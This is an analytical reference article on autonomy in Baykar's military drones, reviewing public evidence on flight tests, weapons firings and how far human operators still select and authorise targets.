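# Autonomy and AI in Baykar's drones: what the aircraft do themselves and what people still decide

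## Baykar's aircraft and what "autonomous" means for them

Baykar is a Turkish company that develops and builds military drones. Its best-known product is the Bayraktar TB2, an armed propeller aircraft that operators control from the ground. Most of its other types are also unmanned combat aerial vehicles (UCAVs), reusable armed aircraft with no one on board. Chief executive Haluk Bayraktar said in the Atlantic Council's *Q&A with Haluk Bayraktar* that the company had grown from five employees in 2004 to more than 6,000 and was building 250 TB2s a year. It earns about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad and has export agreements with 40 countries, according to a company statement in Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026).

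Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar's chairman and chief technology officer, came to the company from research on automation. According to his official biography, Baykar's *Selçuk Bayraktar*, he worked at the University of Pennsylvania from 2002 to 2004 on experiments in which unmanned aircraft flew in formation. He then studied flight control for unmanned helicopters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published papers on landing them at unusual angles. He returned to Turkey in 2007 to lead Baykar's drone programme, and formation flight and landing are still prominent in the company's demonstrations.

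The TB2 has two larger relatives, the ship-capable TB3 and the six-tonne Akıncı. Baykar announced a newer version of the TB2, the TB2T-AI, in *Powered by Artificial Intelligence and a Turbo Engine, Bayraktar TB2T-AI UCAV* (2025). The Kızılelma is a jet. Baykar's *KIZILELMA* lists a top speed of Mach 0.9, a payload of 1.5 tonnes and a radar for finding other aircraft.

Three other Baykar products destroy themselves when they attack. Baykar's *The K2 Kamikaze Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* describes a long-range, one-way attack drone that carries a 200 kg warhead into its target. The Sivrisinek ("mosquito") is smaller, with a 20 kg warhead and a catapult launch. Baykar's *SİVRİSİNEK* classes it as a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area looking for a target. Baykar presents it as its own development, but Sauer (2026), in *SAHA 2026*, calls it a joint Turkish-Pakistani project,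 and Binnie (2026), in *Baykar displays previously little-known one-way attack UAV*, traces it to a ceremony in Karachi in August 2023. The Kemankeş 1 is a 40 kg missile that a TB2, TB3 or Akıncı can carry, according to Baykar's *KEMANKEŞ 1 Mini Intelligent Cruise Missile*. The defence analyst Can Kasapoğlu, in *What Kind of Weapon System Is the Baykar Kemankes?*, places it halfway between a cruise missile and a loitering munition because its camera also lets it scout. Naval Today's *Türkiye’s Bayraktar drone strikes aerial targets with AI-based mini cruise missile* (2025) reported its first launch from an Akıncı.

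| Aircraft | Role | Status | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 | Surveillance and strike | In Turkish service | Since 2014 | Baykar |
| TB2T-AI | TB2 with a turbo engine and three AI computers | In flight tests | 2025 | Baykar |
| TB3 | Armed drone for ships with short runways | First take-off and landing on a ship; later moving into production | 2024 | Baykar; Atlantic Council |
| Akıncı | Larger strike drone | In Turkish service | Since 2021 | Baykar |
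| Kızılelma | Jet-powered unmanned fighter | First three delivered | 2026 | Anadolu Agency |
| K2 | One-way attack drone, range over 2,000 km | Unveiled in March | 2026 | Binnie |
| Sivrisinek | Loitering munition, range about 1,000 km | Officially unveiled in May | 2026 | Sauer |
| Kemankeş 1 | Small air-launched cruise missile | First launch from an Akıncı | 2025 | Naval Today |

### The Kızılelma enters service

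Baykar handed the first three Kızılelmas to the Turkish security forces on 19 November 2026. The aircraft had passed their acceptance tests, and the programme had flown 600 test and training sorties, Anadolu Agency reported, citing a company statement. Baykar had published the first design images in July 2021 and first flew a Kızılelma in December 2022.

The company also said that Turkey was the first country to take an unmanned fighter into its inventory. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) notes that China put the GJ-11, also a jet-powered combat drone, into service in 2025. Baykar's claim therefore holds only if the definition of "fighter" excludes the GJ-11.

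The delivery provides little evidence about autonomy because Baykar did not say how many of the 600 sorties involved weapons, how often an operator took over, or which functions the acceptance tests covered.

### Automatic control, autonomous functions and machine learning

When Haluk Bayraktar told the Atlantic Council that Baykar sees the Kızılelma "as operating on its own with a fleet control system", he meant that it would not need a crewed fighter. The interviewer had asked whether the jet would serve as a "loyal wingman", an escort for a crewed fighter. A few sentences later, Bayraktar spoke of controls that let "few operators" fly it. Out of context, his first remark could suggest that the aircraft has no operators. The word "autonomous" can mislead in the same way in much of what Baykar publishes, because it covers at least three different things.

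Automatic control means holding a value that someone has set. An autopilot, for example, compares the measured heading with the one a person chose and moves the control surfaces until the two match.

An autonomous function is a task that the aircraft completes using its own sensors and software, with no operator input while the task runs. The operator sets the goal and the software works out how to reach it. Baykar says that the TB2T-AI's "dynamic route planning" lets the aircraft calculate its own best path. If it works as described, it would be an autonomous function.

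With machine learning, engineers feed a program many example images and adjust it until its answers are right, instead of writing rules for what a runway looks like from the air. They normally use it for tasks like the TB2T-AI's recognition of runways by camera, though Baykar's release does not describe the training data or give an error rate. Kasapoğlu attributes the Kemankeş's target recognition to machine learning with "convolutional" algorithms, a standard design for analysing images.

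None of the three implies the others. A trained program can mark vehicles on an operator's screen without controlling anything. An aircraft can land itself using satellite positioning and hand-written rules, with no machine learning on board. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, and treats the machine's complexity as a separate matter. It adds that people often use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" for rising degrees of complexity, but that no clear boundary divides the terms.

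Selçuk Bayraktar's biography lists a Turkish patent, numbered 2015/07928, for an "Automatic Takeoff and Landing System for Aircraft", while the product pages for Baykar's Kızılelma and K2 call take-off and landing "autonomous". The newer word is not evidence of newer technology. The claim that the TB2T-AI recognises runways by camera is more informative, because it names a sensor and a task that someone could test.

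### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot use force until a person approves each attack. According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, for example, the American Patriot air-defence system can select targets by itself but engages only after someone presses a "Confirm" button. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive weapons with such a mode in 2015, for attacks that leave a person too little time to react. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

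These labels depend on which steps of an attack the loop includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a radar track, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to the area, switches on its own radar and steers itself into the target. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the final approach. The same distinction matters for the Kızılelma, which carries air-to-air missiles.

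The level of human control can also change from one mission to the next. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". A description of such a weapon's hardware is therefore not enough to establish how a particular army uses it.

Radio range sets a harder limit on human control. Baykar says the basic version of the Sivrisinek can fly 1,000 km but has a direct data link of little more than 10 km. The version with a camera can fly 900 km and has a link of more than 80 km. A TB2, TB3 or Akıncı can relay the signal, but without a relay nobody can call the munition back for most of its flight. The basic version's software still does not pick the target, because the munition has no camera and uses satellite positioning to fly to a place that people programmed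 on the ground.

The definition that campaigners use depends on that difference. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons systems as those that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing, rather than human inputs". After a person switches the system on, software finds a target from cameras, radar or heat signatures, and the weapon fires without anyone approving or reviewing the attack. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but waits for permission to shoot falls outside this definition. So does the basic Sivrisinek, if people set its target before launch. The camera version is harder to classify. It would meet the definition if its software chose a target from the image without anyone's approval, but Binnie describes the camera as a means for the operator to find targets.

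Human Rights Watch wants a treaty, but its definition has no legal force. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Kızılelma handover, states meeting in Geneva again failed to open treaty negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

### The steps of a mission

Scharre and Horowitz call it "meaningless" to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. They point out that a land mine and a toaster both run with humans out of the loop once someone has set them, but differ in the task they perform. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), accordingly sorts autonomy by function, with separate headings for mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring the machine's own condition.

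A Baykar aircraft's strike mission has roughly nine steps: taking off, navigating, keeping formation, finding a target, identifying it, tracking it, deciding whether to attack, releasing the weapon, and landing. Engineers can automate any of these and leave others to a person.

The flying steps have clear measures of success, such as whether the aircraft is on the runway and how many metres its estimated position is off. Navigation gets harder when an enemy jams or falsifies satellite positioning signals (GNSS, which includes GPS). Baykar addresses this with visual navigation, which matches camera images to known terrain. To keep formation, an aircraft must also hold a set position relative to other moving aircraft.

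The phrase "target detection" can obscure the differences between finding, identifying and tracking. Finding means noticing that something is there. Identifying means establishing what it is and whose it is, and a camera image may be enough to establish only one of these. Tracking means keeping the sensor on an object already chosen, which software can do without knowing what the object is. The decision to attack also depends on things that no image contains, such as orders, the law and who else is nearby. Weapons release, the command that fires or drops the weapon, has the gravest consequences, although it is technically the simplest step.

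Baykar's broadest claims cover only part of this list. Baykar writes of the Kızılelma that "Every phase, from take off to landing, is autonomous," but the specification table on the same page lists those phases as take-off, landing, cruise and taxi, which all concern flying. For the K2, Baykar lists two forms of attack. In a "coordinate-based dive attack", someone has supplied the location. In a "visual target dive attack", the drone follows an image, but it is unclear whether a person or the software picked the object in it.

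Some steps occur twice when one unmanned machine launches another. An Akıncı's operators may find a target and order the launch of a Kemankeş, which has its own camera and recognition software for the approach. The Akıncı can relay video to the ground station, so a person could in principle watch the whole attack. Kasapoglu wrote that the first versions would not be "human-out-of-the-loop".

### What each kind of evidence can show

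Baykar's releases are good evidence of specifications and of what the company wants buyers to believe, but weak evidence of performance. Their headings can also claim more than the text supports. In a release about a demonstration of the K2 and the Sivrisinek, Baykar (2026) put the heading "Autonomous target detection and strike" above a paragraph about drones diving on "designated coordinates", which doesn't require detecting a target. TurDef's *Baykar Demonstrates Sivrisinek and K2 Kamikaze UAVs* (2026) called the dives simulated.

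Test footage is somewhat better evidence. It can show that an aircraft existed and made a particular manoeuvre, but the company chooses the shots, and an autonomous turn looks the same on film as one an operator commanded. Specialists can still find details in it that the company did not report. Binnie counted 16 Sivrisineks in the video of that demonstration, while Baykar stated in its release that ten joined the flight.

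Outside observers' reports rank higher only when the observer has seen or checked something. The Aviationist (2025) took its account of the TB2T-AI's autonomy from a Turkish outlet, and that account closely matches Baykar's own release. Anadolu Agency, Al-Monitor and Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service* all reported that three Kızılelmas were handed over, but they all took that number from Baykar.

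Turkish coverage needs particular care because state and pro-government media have a political reason, as well as a patriotic one, to repeat the company's account without testing it. Anadolu is the state news agency, and Selçuk Bayraktar has been married since 2016 to Sümeyye Erdoğan Bayraktar, a daughter of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The president also publicly welcomed the Kızılelma delivery. The dates and delivery numbers in this coverage are probably sound, since errors would be easy to expose. Claims about what the software does are much harder for outsiders to check.

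Combat is the most demanding test because the enemy is trying to defeat the aircraft. In its TB2T-AI announcement, Baykar named Ukraine among the wars in which the TB2 had played "a crucial role". The Aviationist recalled the heavy TB2 losses there to Russian electronic warfare and suggested that they may have led Baykar to make the new version resistant to jamming. Wreckage and strike videos can show that a drone was lost or that a weapon hit, but they rarely show whether a person or a program selected the target.

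## Flight tests: takeoff, landing, navigation and formation flying

Baykar has published more about how its aircraft fly than about how they find or attack targets. Most of the tests took place at Baykar's airfields in Keşan and Çorlu, in north-western Turkey, or on the TCG Anadolu, an amphibious assault ship that the Turkish navy now also uses as a drone carrier.

### Landing on a ship

A runway on land is fixed, so landing software can store its position, height and direction and steer the aircraft down a line that ends there. A ship's deck moves during the approach as the ship sails forward and waves roll it from side to side, tip the bow up and down and lift the deck. The aircraft has to keep measuring where the deck is relative to itself and aim for where it will be at touchdown. Wind flowing around the ship's superstructure also makes the air rough in the last few seconds, when the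 aircraft is slow and has little height to spare. If the aircraft touches down too far along a short deck, it may not have room to stop.

The TB3 stops on the deck using its own brakes, according to The Aviationist's *Turkey’s TB3 UCAV Flies from TCG Anadolu in NATO’s Steadfast Dart 26* (2026). Many large carriers instead stretch steel cables across the deck to catch a hook on the aircraft. The TB3 is fairly light, with a maximum take-off weight of 1,450 kg and a 14-metre wingspan (Jennings, 2024, *Türkiye flies TB3 UCAV from Anadolu aircraft carrier*). It takes off from a ramp at the end of the deck, which Kalaycı (2026), in *Bayraktar TB3, TCG Anadolu'dan Otonom Uçuş Gerçekleştirdi*, puts at 12 degrees.

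Baykar told Jennings that it had simulated "thousands" of deck landings before it tried a real one. The TB3 first took off from the Anadolu and landed back on it on 19 November 2024, and Baykar called the landing fully autonomous. The Aviationist reported that the control software kept the aircraft stable in a significant crosswind. On 22 April 2025 the TB3 made four more take-offs and landings in the Gulf of Saros, the last of them at sunset. Baykar's *Bayraktar TB3 Completes 4 Successful Sorties on TCG Anadolu* (2025) credits "AI algorithms" with supporting these landings but does not explain what the algorithms did.

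Baykar gave more detail about the next trials, from 28 May to 2 June. Its *Bayraktar TB3 Completes 100 Sorties Onboard Vessel* (2025) lists four functions that worked from camera images: detecting the ship, identifying the runway on it, following a visual line and estimating the landing angle. These are plausible steps in a landing by sight, but Baykar did not say whether the camera alone guided the aircraft onto the deck or ran alongside another system while engineers compared the two.

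Baykar counted 101 TB3 deck flights by 2 June 2025. The Aviationist reported 232 "during the exercise" in February 2026, meaning NATO's Steadfast Dart in the Baltic, but this is almost certainly the running total, since TurDef's *Baykar Shows Automatic Landing System for Bayraktar TB3* (2026) gave the total at that time as "more than 200". The Turkish defence ministry's latest count, in DHA's *MSB* of 9 November 2026, is 355 "landings and take-offs". The ministry must have counted each flight once, because counting landings and take-offs separately would give fewer than 180 flights, below the February figure. The TB3 has made more than 3,275 flights in all, according to Kalaycı, so about one in nine started from the ship.

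### Did the TB3 land without aids?

In April 2025 Baykar wrote that the TB3 had landed "without the use of any landing assistance equipment", as in earlier trials. Ten months later TurDef described a two-part automatic landing system, developed for the Anadolu and the TB3, that uses communications and image processing. The Aviationist reported that the deck markings and flight path were digitally highlighted in footage from the Baltic, taken from both the aircraft and the ship.

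The two accounts are consistent if Baykar meant mechanical equipment, such as cables and hooks, or if the company added the communications part after April 2025. They conflict if "any landing assistance equipment" included electronics on the ship and the system was already in use. The first explanation seems most likely to me given how the phrase is ordinarily used, but the public record does not settle it, because Baykar did not define the phrase and TurDef did not report when the system was installed.

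The difference matters in war because an enemy who jams the radio link can make a landing fail if it depends on data from the ship, but not if it depends only on the aircraft's own camera. TurDef did not specify what information passes over the link or whether the TB3 can land without it.

The Baltic trials took place in harsher weather. The Aviationist reported temperatures of −6°C and strong winds, and the analyst Kasapoglu (2026) mentions heavy seas. But Baykar's own staff on board operated the drone, so the exercise does not show how well navy crews can run the system.

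### Finding the way without satellites

In its announcement of the TB2T-AI, Baykar listed four flight functions: visual navigation, runway recognition, dynamic route planning and automatic return to base.

Visual navigation is the most important of these against an enemy with electronic warfare equipment. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a much closer transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. The usual fallback is inertial navigation. Sensors measure the aircraft's accelerations and turns, and software uses these to estimate its position from the last known one. Small errors add up, so the estimate gets less accurate the longer the flight lasts.

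Each time the camera's view matches the stored terrain, the software can use the new position to correct that drift. Radio jamming doesn't affect this, because the camera senses only light. But cloud can block the view, snow can change how the ground looks, and open sea has almost nothing to match. Baykar says the K2 has a steerable camera that scans the terrain and a second, night-capable camera under the fuselage, according to Army Recognition's *Baykar's K2 Kamikaze Strike UAV Swarm Patrol Test Reshapes Autonomous Air Warfare* (2026). The second camera should help in the dark but not above cloud.

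It is uncertain how far the aircraft can do without satellite navigation (GNSS). TurDef's *Bayraktar TB2T-AI Recovers From Spin Autonomously* makes the modest claim that the TB2T-AI has "less GNSS dependence". Baykar made a stronger claim after its demonstration of 17 April 2026, writing that the K2 and the Sivrisinek had navigated in a "GNSS-denied environment". It did not explain whether engineers had jammed the signals or switched off the receivers, and it gave no position error in metres. The basic Sivrisinek has no camera, so Baykar's claim about that aircraft can apply only to the version with one.

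Runway recognition would let the TB2T-AI land at an airfield where satellite positioning has failed. In November 2026, an Akıncı and a TB2 landed on a highway between Manisa and Balıkesir and took off again. Baykar does not say in its summary (2026) whether they did so autonomously or how they found the landing strip.

Baykar gives little detail about the other two functions. Dynamic route planning finds the "most optimal" path, but Baykar did not say what it optimizes for, and the best path for saving fuel may differ from the best path for avoiding radar. Automatic return works "in the event of a mid-flight emergency". If the aircraft loses its radio link, it can fly home on a stored route. If the engine has stopped, home may be out of gliding range, and the software would need to choose another landing site.

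### Rolls and spins

On 31 May 2024 a TB2 flew an autonomous barrel roll, a manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls through a full turn while following a corkscrew path. Baykar called it a world first for an armed drone. TurDef describes the roll as a way to evade missiles and suggests the TB2 may be a testbed for manoeuvres meant for the Kızılelma. The testbed explanation is plausible because the TB2 is a slow propeller aircraft, and a roll is unlikely to save it from a modern missile.

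The spin recovery that Baykar announced on 9 April 2025 has a clearer use. In a spin, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, one more than the other, and the aircraft rotates as it falls. A pilot usually recovers by cutting the power, applying rudder against the rotation and lowering the nose until air flows properly over the wings again. A remote operator would have to do this from a spinning and possibly delayed video picture, so there is a good case for leaving it to onboard software. According to Baykar's *Bayraktar TB2 Breaks New Ground Once Again* (2025), the company deliberately put a TB2 into a spin and the software returned it to level flight.

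It is less clear that AI was involved, since hand-written rules could produce the same recovery. FlightGlobal, which attributes the "world-first" claim to Baykar, reported that the manoeuvre used algorithms developed with artificial intelligence. TurDef identified the aircraft as the TB2T-AI and saw the test as evidence of its new AI features. Baykar wrote only of "advanced control algorithms" on a TB2 and described the TB2T-AI separately, as a new version still in testing.

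### The Kızılelma in formation

An aircraft in formation can get its neighbours' positions over a data link, measure them with its own sensors, or do both. The closer together the aircraft fly, the less time the software has to correct an error.

Two Kızılelma prototypes flew together at Çorlu on 27 December 2025. Baykar's *Bayraktar Kızılelma Performs Formation Flight Using Smart Fleet Autonomy* (2025) calls this the first autonomous close formation flight by two unmanned fighters, but does not give the distance between them. The jets took off one after the other, formed up at altitude and flew a combat air patrol, in which fighters circle an area, ready to intercept intruders.

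The flight involved no combat, although Baykar credited it to an "autonomous combat pilot". The jets patrolled "along a predefined route" that people had chosen, and Baykar mentioned no intruder for them to find. The software's job was to fly the route and keep the aircraft in position. In the release, Baykar presented autonomous interception only as a forecast.

Another Turkish manufacturer, TUSAŞ (Turkish Aerospace), had already flown its Hürjet jet in autonomous formation with its unmanned Anka-III, according to TurDef's *Leonardo repositions M-346 for MUM-T with KIZILELMA trials*. Baykar's claim to a "first" still holds because the Hürjet has a crew.

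In May 2026 the Kızılelma also flew with a crewed jet, the M-346, built by the Italian company Leonardo. According to the companies' joint statement, printed in EDR Magazine's *Leonardo and Baykar set major milestone for advanced crewed/uncrewed capability development*, the Kızılelma taxied, took off and joined the M-346 autonomously. The M-346 then took "full control" of it. The M-346's pilots ordered changes of position, separations and rejoins, and the Kızılelma's software carried them out. A second Italian jet flew alongside as a safety aircraft.

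Reports differ on how many Kızılelmas were in the test. The Aviationist (2026) wrote in June that there was one. After a briefing at the Farnborough air show in July, D'Urso (2026), in *Leonardo and Baykar Share Details of K-SWARM Test with M-346F and Kizilelma*, wrote that the M-346 took control of two. Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar ve Leonardo, insanlı ve insansız savaş uçaklarının uçuş testlerinin perde arkasını* (2026) covered the same briefing and mentioned only one. Controlling two at once would be a harder test, because the pilots would have to divide their attention and the drones would have to avoid each other.

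According to the joint statement, better AI will let unmanned aircraft "incrementally shift from remote piloting to autonomy". This suggests that the May flights were nearer the start of that shift than the end. Leonardo and Baykar plan more complex tests.

### The K2 "swarm"

Baykar introduced the K2 by flying five of them in formation over the Gulf of Saros on 13 and 14 March 2026. They flew in a right echelon (a diagonal line), a straight line and a V. According to Baykar's *K2 Kamikaze UAV Takes the Field*, each aircraft used "artificial intelligence, sensors, and software" to work out its position relative to the others and kept its place "without error". Aircraft in formation always shift slightly relative to each other, so "without error" presumably means that they stayed within some limit, which Baykar has not published.

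In another test, which Baykar announced in April, the K2s flew a simulated air patrol with an Akıncı that appeared to lead them. *Baykar's K2 Kamikaze UAV Completes Swarm Test with AKINCI* (Azman, 2026) points out that one-way attack drones do not normally fly air patrols and suggests that Baykar may be testing software for the Kızılelma.

In a larger demonstration on 17 April, five K2s took off within five minutes and flew several formations. Ten Sivrisineks then formed up beneath them. After the simulated dives, a TB2, a TB3 and an Akıncı joined them in a V of 18 aircraft. On 1 August ten K2s took off together, held their positions and landed in sequence, according to Quwa's *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft in Autonomous Formation* (2026).

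Quwa, a defence news and analysis site, concluded that the August flight established "station-keeping and relative navigation" in a formation of ten aircraft, up from five. Station-keeping means holding an assigned place, and relative navigation means knowing where the other aircraft are. The increase is a real step because it raises the number of pairs that could collide from 10 to 45.

A swarm in the stronger sense also divides up work. Suppose ten drones must search an area for three targets and attack them. They need to decide which drone searches where, how many attack each target and which one takes over if the enemy shoots another down. They also need to agree on this when some radio links fail, or two may attack the same target while another escapes. Formation flying requires none of these decisions, because engineers can give each drone a fixed offset from a leader, such as 100 metres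 behind and 50 metres to the right, and the group will hold its shape wherever the leader goes.

Baykar says Sivrisineks can share detected targets with one another, which is one feature of the stronger kind of swarm, but its account of the April demonstration does not describe them doing so. In October 2026 Baykar listed "autonomous swarm operations" among the capabilities on display at the Ateş Serbest military exercise, without saying what the swarm did.

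The difference between flying in formation and dividing up tasks may not matter much to some buyers. In Breaking Defense's *Baykar unveils K2 Kamikaze drone with AI, swarming capabilities* (2026), Serhat Süha Çubukçuoğlu, an analyst in Abu Dhabi, said swarming would appeal to countries that want to saturate air defences but cannot afford many cruise missiles. Ten drones that arrive together on fixed coordinates could do that without dividing up tasks, but flying in formation would not be enough against targets that move or hide.

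There is also little evidence for claims about human supervision of the K2. Quwa cites "independent coverage" of a human-on-the-loop model for the formation flying. This coverage is probably an Army Recognition article, which uses very similar words but says only that the test "points toward" such a model. Its analyst was interpreting Baykar's material and did not report watching the operators work. The description also concerns flying and does not specify whether a person must approve an attack.

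### Failures, jamming and interventions

Baykar chooses when to fly, in what weather and which flights to publicise. It reports successes and totals, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts, including landings that the software or an operator broke off. Even if all 355 deck flights ended safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8 per cent, or one landing in 118, by a common statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials). That calculation assumes that every landing was equally hard, so it is a poor guide to landings in a storm. Baykar described one successful spin recovery, which is compatible with almost any failure rate.

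Jamming is harder to stage realistically. In a test, engineers know which signals will disappear and when. An enemy can jam satellite positioning and the data links at the same time, switch methods during the attack, or send false positions that look plausible. This matters especially for formations, because drones that rely on exchanging their positions could lose track of one another just as they lose satellite positioning. Baykar has not published a test of a K2 or Kızılelma formation under such conditions.

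Baykar also has not disclosed how many times a person stepped in, or whether an operator ever had to correct the spacing. It wrote that staff "closely monitored" the two Kızılelmas in December 2025, and footage of the K2 patrol test shows live displays in a command centre. Such supervision is normal and sensible for a prototype.

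## Weapons tests and combat use: who picks the target and who fires

### The TB2's crew

The TB2 has fought in Karabakh, Libya, Syria and Ukraine and has flown more than 1.25 million hours, according to Baykar's *Bayraktar TB2*. Its crew works in a control station on a truck. Baykar lists a pilot console, a payload operator console and an image exploitation console, which help show who does what in an attack. The payload is the equipment the aircraft carries, including its camera and laser. Image exploitation means studying the video to work out what it shows.

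The Guardian's *Bayraktar TB2 drone* (2022) also lists three people in the station, including a pilot and a payload operator. Prescott (2022), in *How a Turkish-Built Drone Became an Overnight Game-Changer*, counts two qualified operators. The two counts are consistent if the third person analyses images rather than operates the aircraft.

An attack with a laser-guided weapon probably goes as follows. The autopilot flies the route while the pilot supervises. The payload operator searches the ground with the camera, and the crew judge from the picture what they have found. The operator then points the laser at the target, and after release the weapon steers towards the reflected laser light. The laser has to stay on the target until impact, so the crew keep some control after firing and can swing the beam away if a civilian walks into view.

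Prescott notes that the TB2's crew can also mark a target for another aircraft to strike. The crew then finds and tracks the target, but someone else releases the weapon.

It is less clear who gives permission to fire. Baykar's video system can show the live picture to many users at once, so the officer who approves an attack may be far from the truck. The system stores all the video in 30-minute files, and users can add notes and build a mission log from them. Armed forces that use it could therefore reconstruct many of their own strikes in detail, even though outsiders cannot.

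All of this suggests a human in the loop, but the evidence is limited. The sources are a manufacturer's product page, a newspaper graphic and a student paper by a Canadian major. They describe equipment and crew positions, not an actual strike.

The crew's control after release also depends on the weapon. Baykar now lists satellite-guided and infrared-guided munitions and small cruise missiles for the TB2, none of which require anyone to hold a laser on the target. In November 2026 Baykar announced that a TB2 had hit "designated targets" with two small FPV ("first-person view") attack drones launched in flight. A pilot normally steers an FPV drone by watching video from its nose camera, but Baykar's summary does not mention who steered these two.

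### Bombs and missiles from the Kızılelma

A ground controller commanded the weapons release in the Kızılelma's first firing, which is the clearest evidence of who releases the aircraft's weapons. Baykar announced the firing on 8 October 2025. A prototype flew two sorties from Çorlu and dropped two inert weapons, a Tolun glide bomb and a TEBER-82 guided bomb. According to The Aviationist's *Kizilelma Conducts First Live Fire Trials* (2025), the controller gave the command from a console with several screens, and both bombs hit a marked target on the ground.

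The Tolun steers to a position using satellite and inertial navigation, so people had chosen the target before the bomb left the aircraft. The TEBER-82 can also follow a laser. The Kızılelma did not have to search for a target in either drop.

Later bombing tests relied more on the aircraft's own sensors. In late June 2026 a Kızılelma marked a fixed ground target with its Toygun, a camera and laser system made by the Turkish electronics company Aselsan, and hit it with two guided bombs. Quwa's *KIZILELMA Strikes with ASELSAN’s TOYGUN in First Fully Indigenous Guidance Test* (2026) concluded that the aircraft can find and attack its own targets without another aircraft to mark them. The test is stronger evidence that the Kızılelma can mark and attack a target by itself than that it can find one. A test team normally knows where its fixed target is, so the hit shows that the Toygun can hold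 a laser on an object, which is easier than finding one among many.

On 13 July 2026, a Kızılelma fired a supersonic JET-230 missile at a naval target more than 120 km away. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* (2026) says that Selçuk Bayraktar "personally led the test", but not who gave the firing command or which sensor located the target. On 25 and 28 July, the same aircraft dropped a TEBER-82 and a Tolun from its internal weapons bay, and both hit "designated targets", according to Baykar's *KIZILELMA SUCCESSFULLY COMPLETES FIRST FIRING TESTS FROM ITS INTERNAL WEAPONS BAY* (2026). Baykar usually writes that the Kızılelma "fired", which doesn't show whether an operator or a program sent the command.

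### The air-to-air shot of November 2025

In its best-known test, the Kızılelma shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Black Sea off Sinop with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish beyond-visual-range missile. Baykar dates the shot to 29 November 2025, while the defence news sites The Aviationist (2025) and The War Zone give 28 November. Baykar had announced a rehearsal on 20 November. Daily Sabah's *Turkish unmanned fighter Kızılelma conducts historic F-16 test* (2025) reported that the Kızılelma had locked on to an F-16 and simulated a Gökdoğan hit.

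Baykar described the live shot in a release published in Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025). The Kızılelma's own Murad radar detected and tracked the target, and the aircraft fired once the radar had "precisely marked" it. Five F-16s took part, and the air force commander and Selçuk Bayraktar watched from F-16 cockpits. Baykar does not say in the release who authorised the shot.

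The War Zone's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) raised questions about sensors and control. The Kızılelma might have found the target with its radar or the Toygun's infrared search system, or one of the F-16s might have found the target and sent it the data. Control could have come from the F-16s, the ground or both.

Yaylali also reported, in *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*, that the Murad detected the target, which partly answers the question about sensors. But his report seems to rest on the same companies' account, and Aselsan told him that the aircraft's data link was active during the engagement. The link could have carried target data from an F-16, commands from an operator, or only routine status reports.

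Aselsan also said that the Kızılelma's friend-or-foe system was switched on. The system sends a coded radio signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer may not be hostile, since it could be a civilian airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transmitter. The team did not face that problem in the test because it had launched the target itself.

It remains unclear whether a person authorized the Kızılelma to fire. *Not today, but soon* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, calls it "most unlikely" that the aircraft fired without human permission, because Baykar and the air force would have wanted tight control over a first test. This inference is strong because senior commanders were flying nearby and a ground controller had released the aircraft's bombs seven weeks earlier.

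The Strategist also suggests that the person who authorised the shot was probably in one of the F-16s, but a ground station seems more likely. The War Zone notes that control from a crewed fighter would have been a very significant achievement for Turkey, and Baykar, which usually publicises its firsts, did not claim it. However, an officer in an F-16 could have given permission by radio while someone on the ground sent the command.

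The missile needed less help after launch. Yaylali describes the Gökdoğan as a fire-and-forget weapon with its own radar seeker, a range of more than 65 km and the option of receiving updates in flight. As with the American AMRAAM, a person can control the launch but have no part in the final approach.

### The Australian test and earlier drone shots

In December 2025, less than two weeks after the Kızılelma's shot, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an unmanned jet developed in Australia, also hit a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Boeing published much more about who did what. According to The Strategist's summary, the crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet detected, identified and tracked the target and sent the data to the Ghost Bat. The Ghost Bat manoeuvred into position and fired after an operator aboard a third aircraft, an E-7A Wedgetail, gave permission.

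If Baykar's account is right, the Kızılelma did more of its own sensing than the Ghost Bat, which relied on the Super Hornet for target data. That does not make the Kızılelma more autonomous in deciding to attack. Boeing gave the role of the person who granted permission, while Baykar did not say who granted it.

American drones had fired air-to-air missiles before Baykar's did, so the company's claim to a "first" is too broad. According to The War Zone, a Predator drone that the US Air Force had armed with Stinger missiles under an urgent programme in 2002 fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 before the fighter shot it down. In a 2017 test, a larger American drone, the MQ-9 Reaper, downed a target drone with a Sidewinder missile. Baykar's release wrongly states that "no other unmanned platform" had achieved air-to-air firing, and The Strategist made the same mistake when it wrote that no uncrewed aircraft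 was known to have fired an air-to-air missile before.

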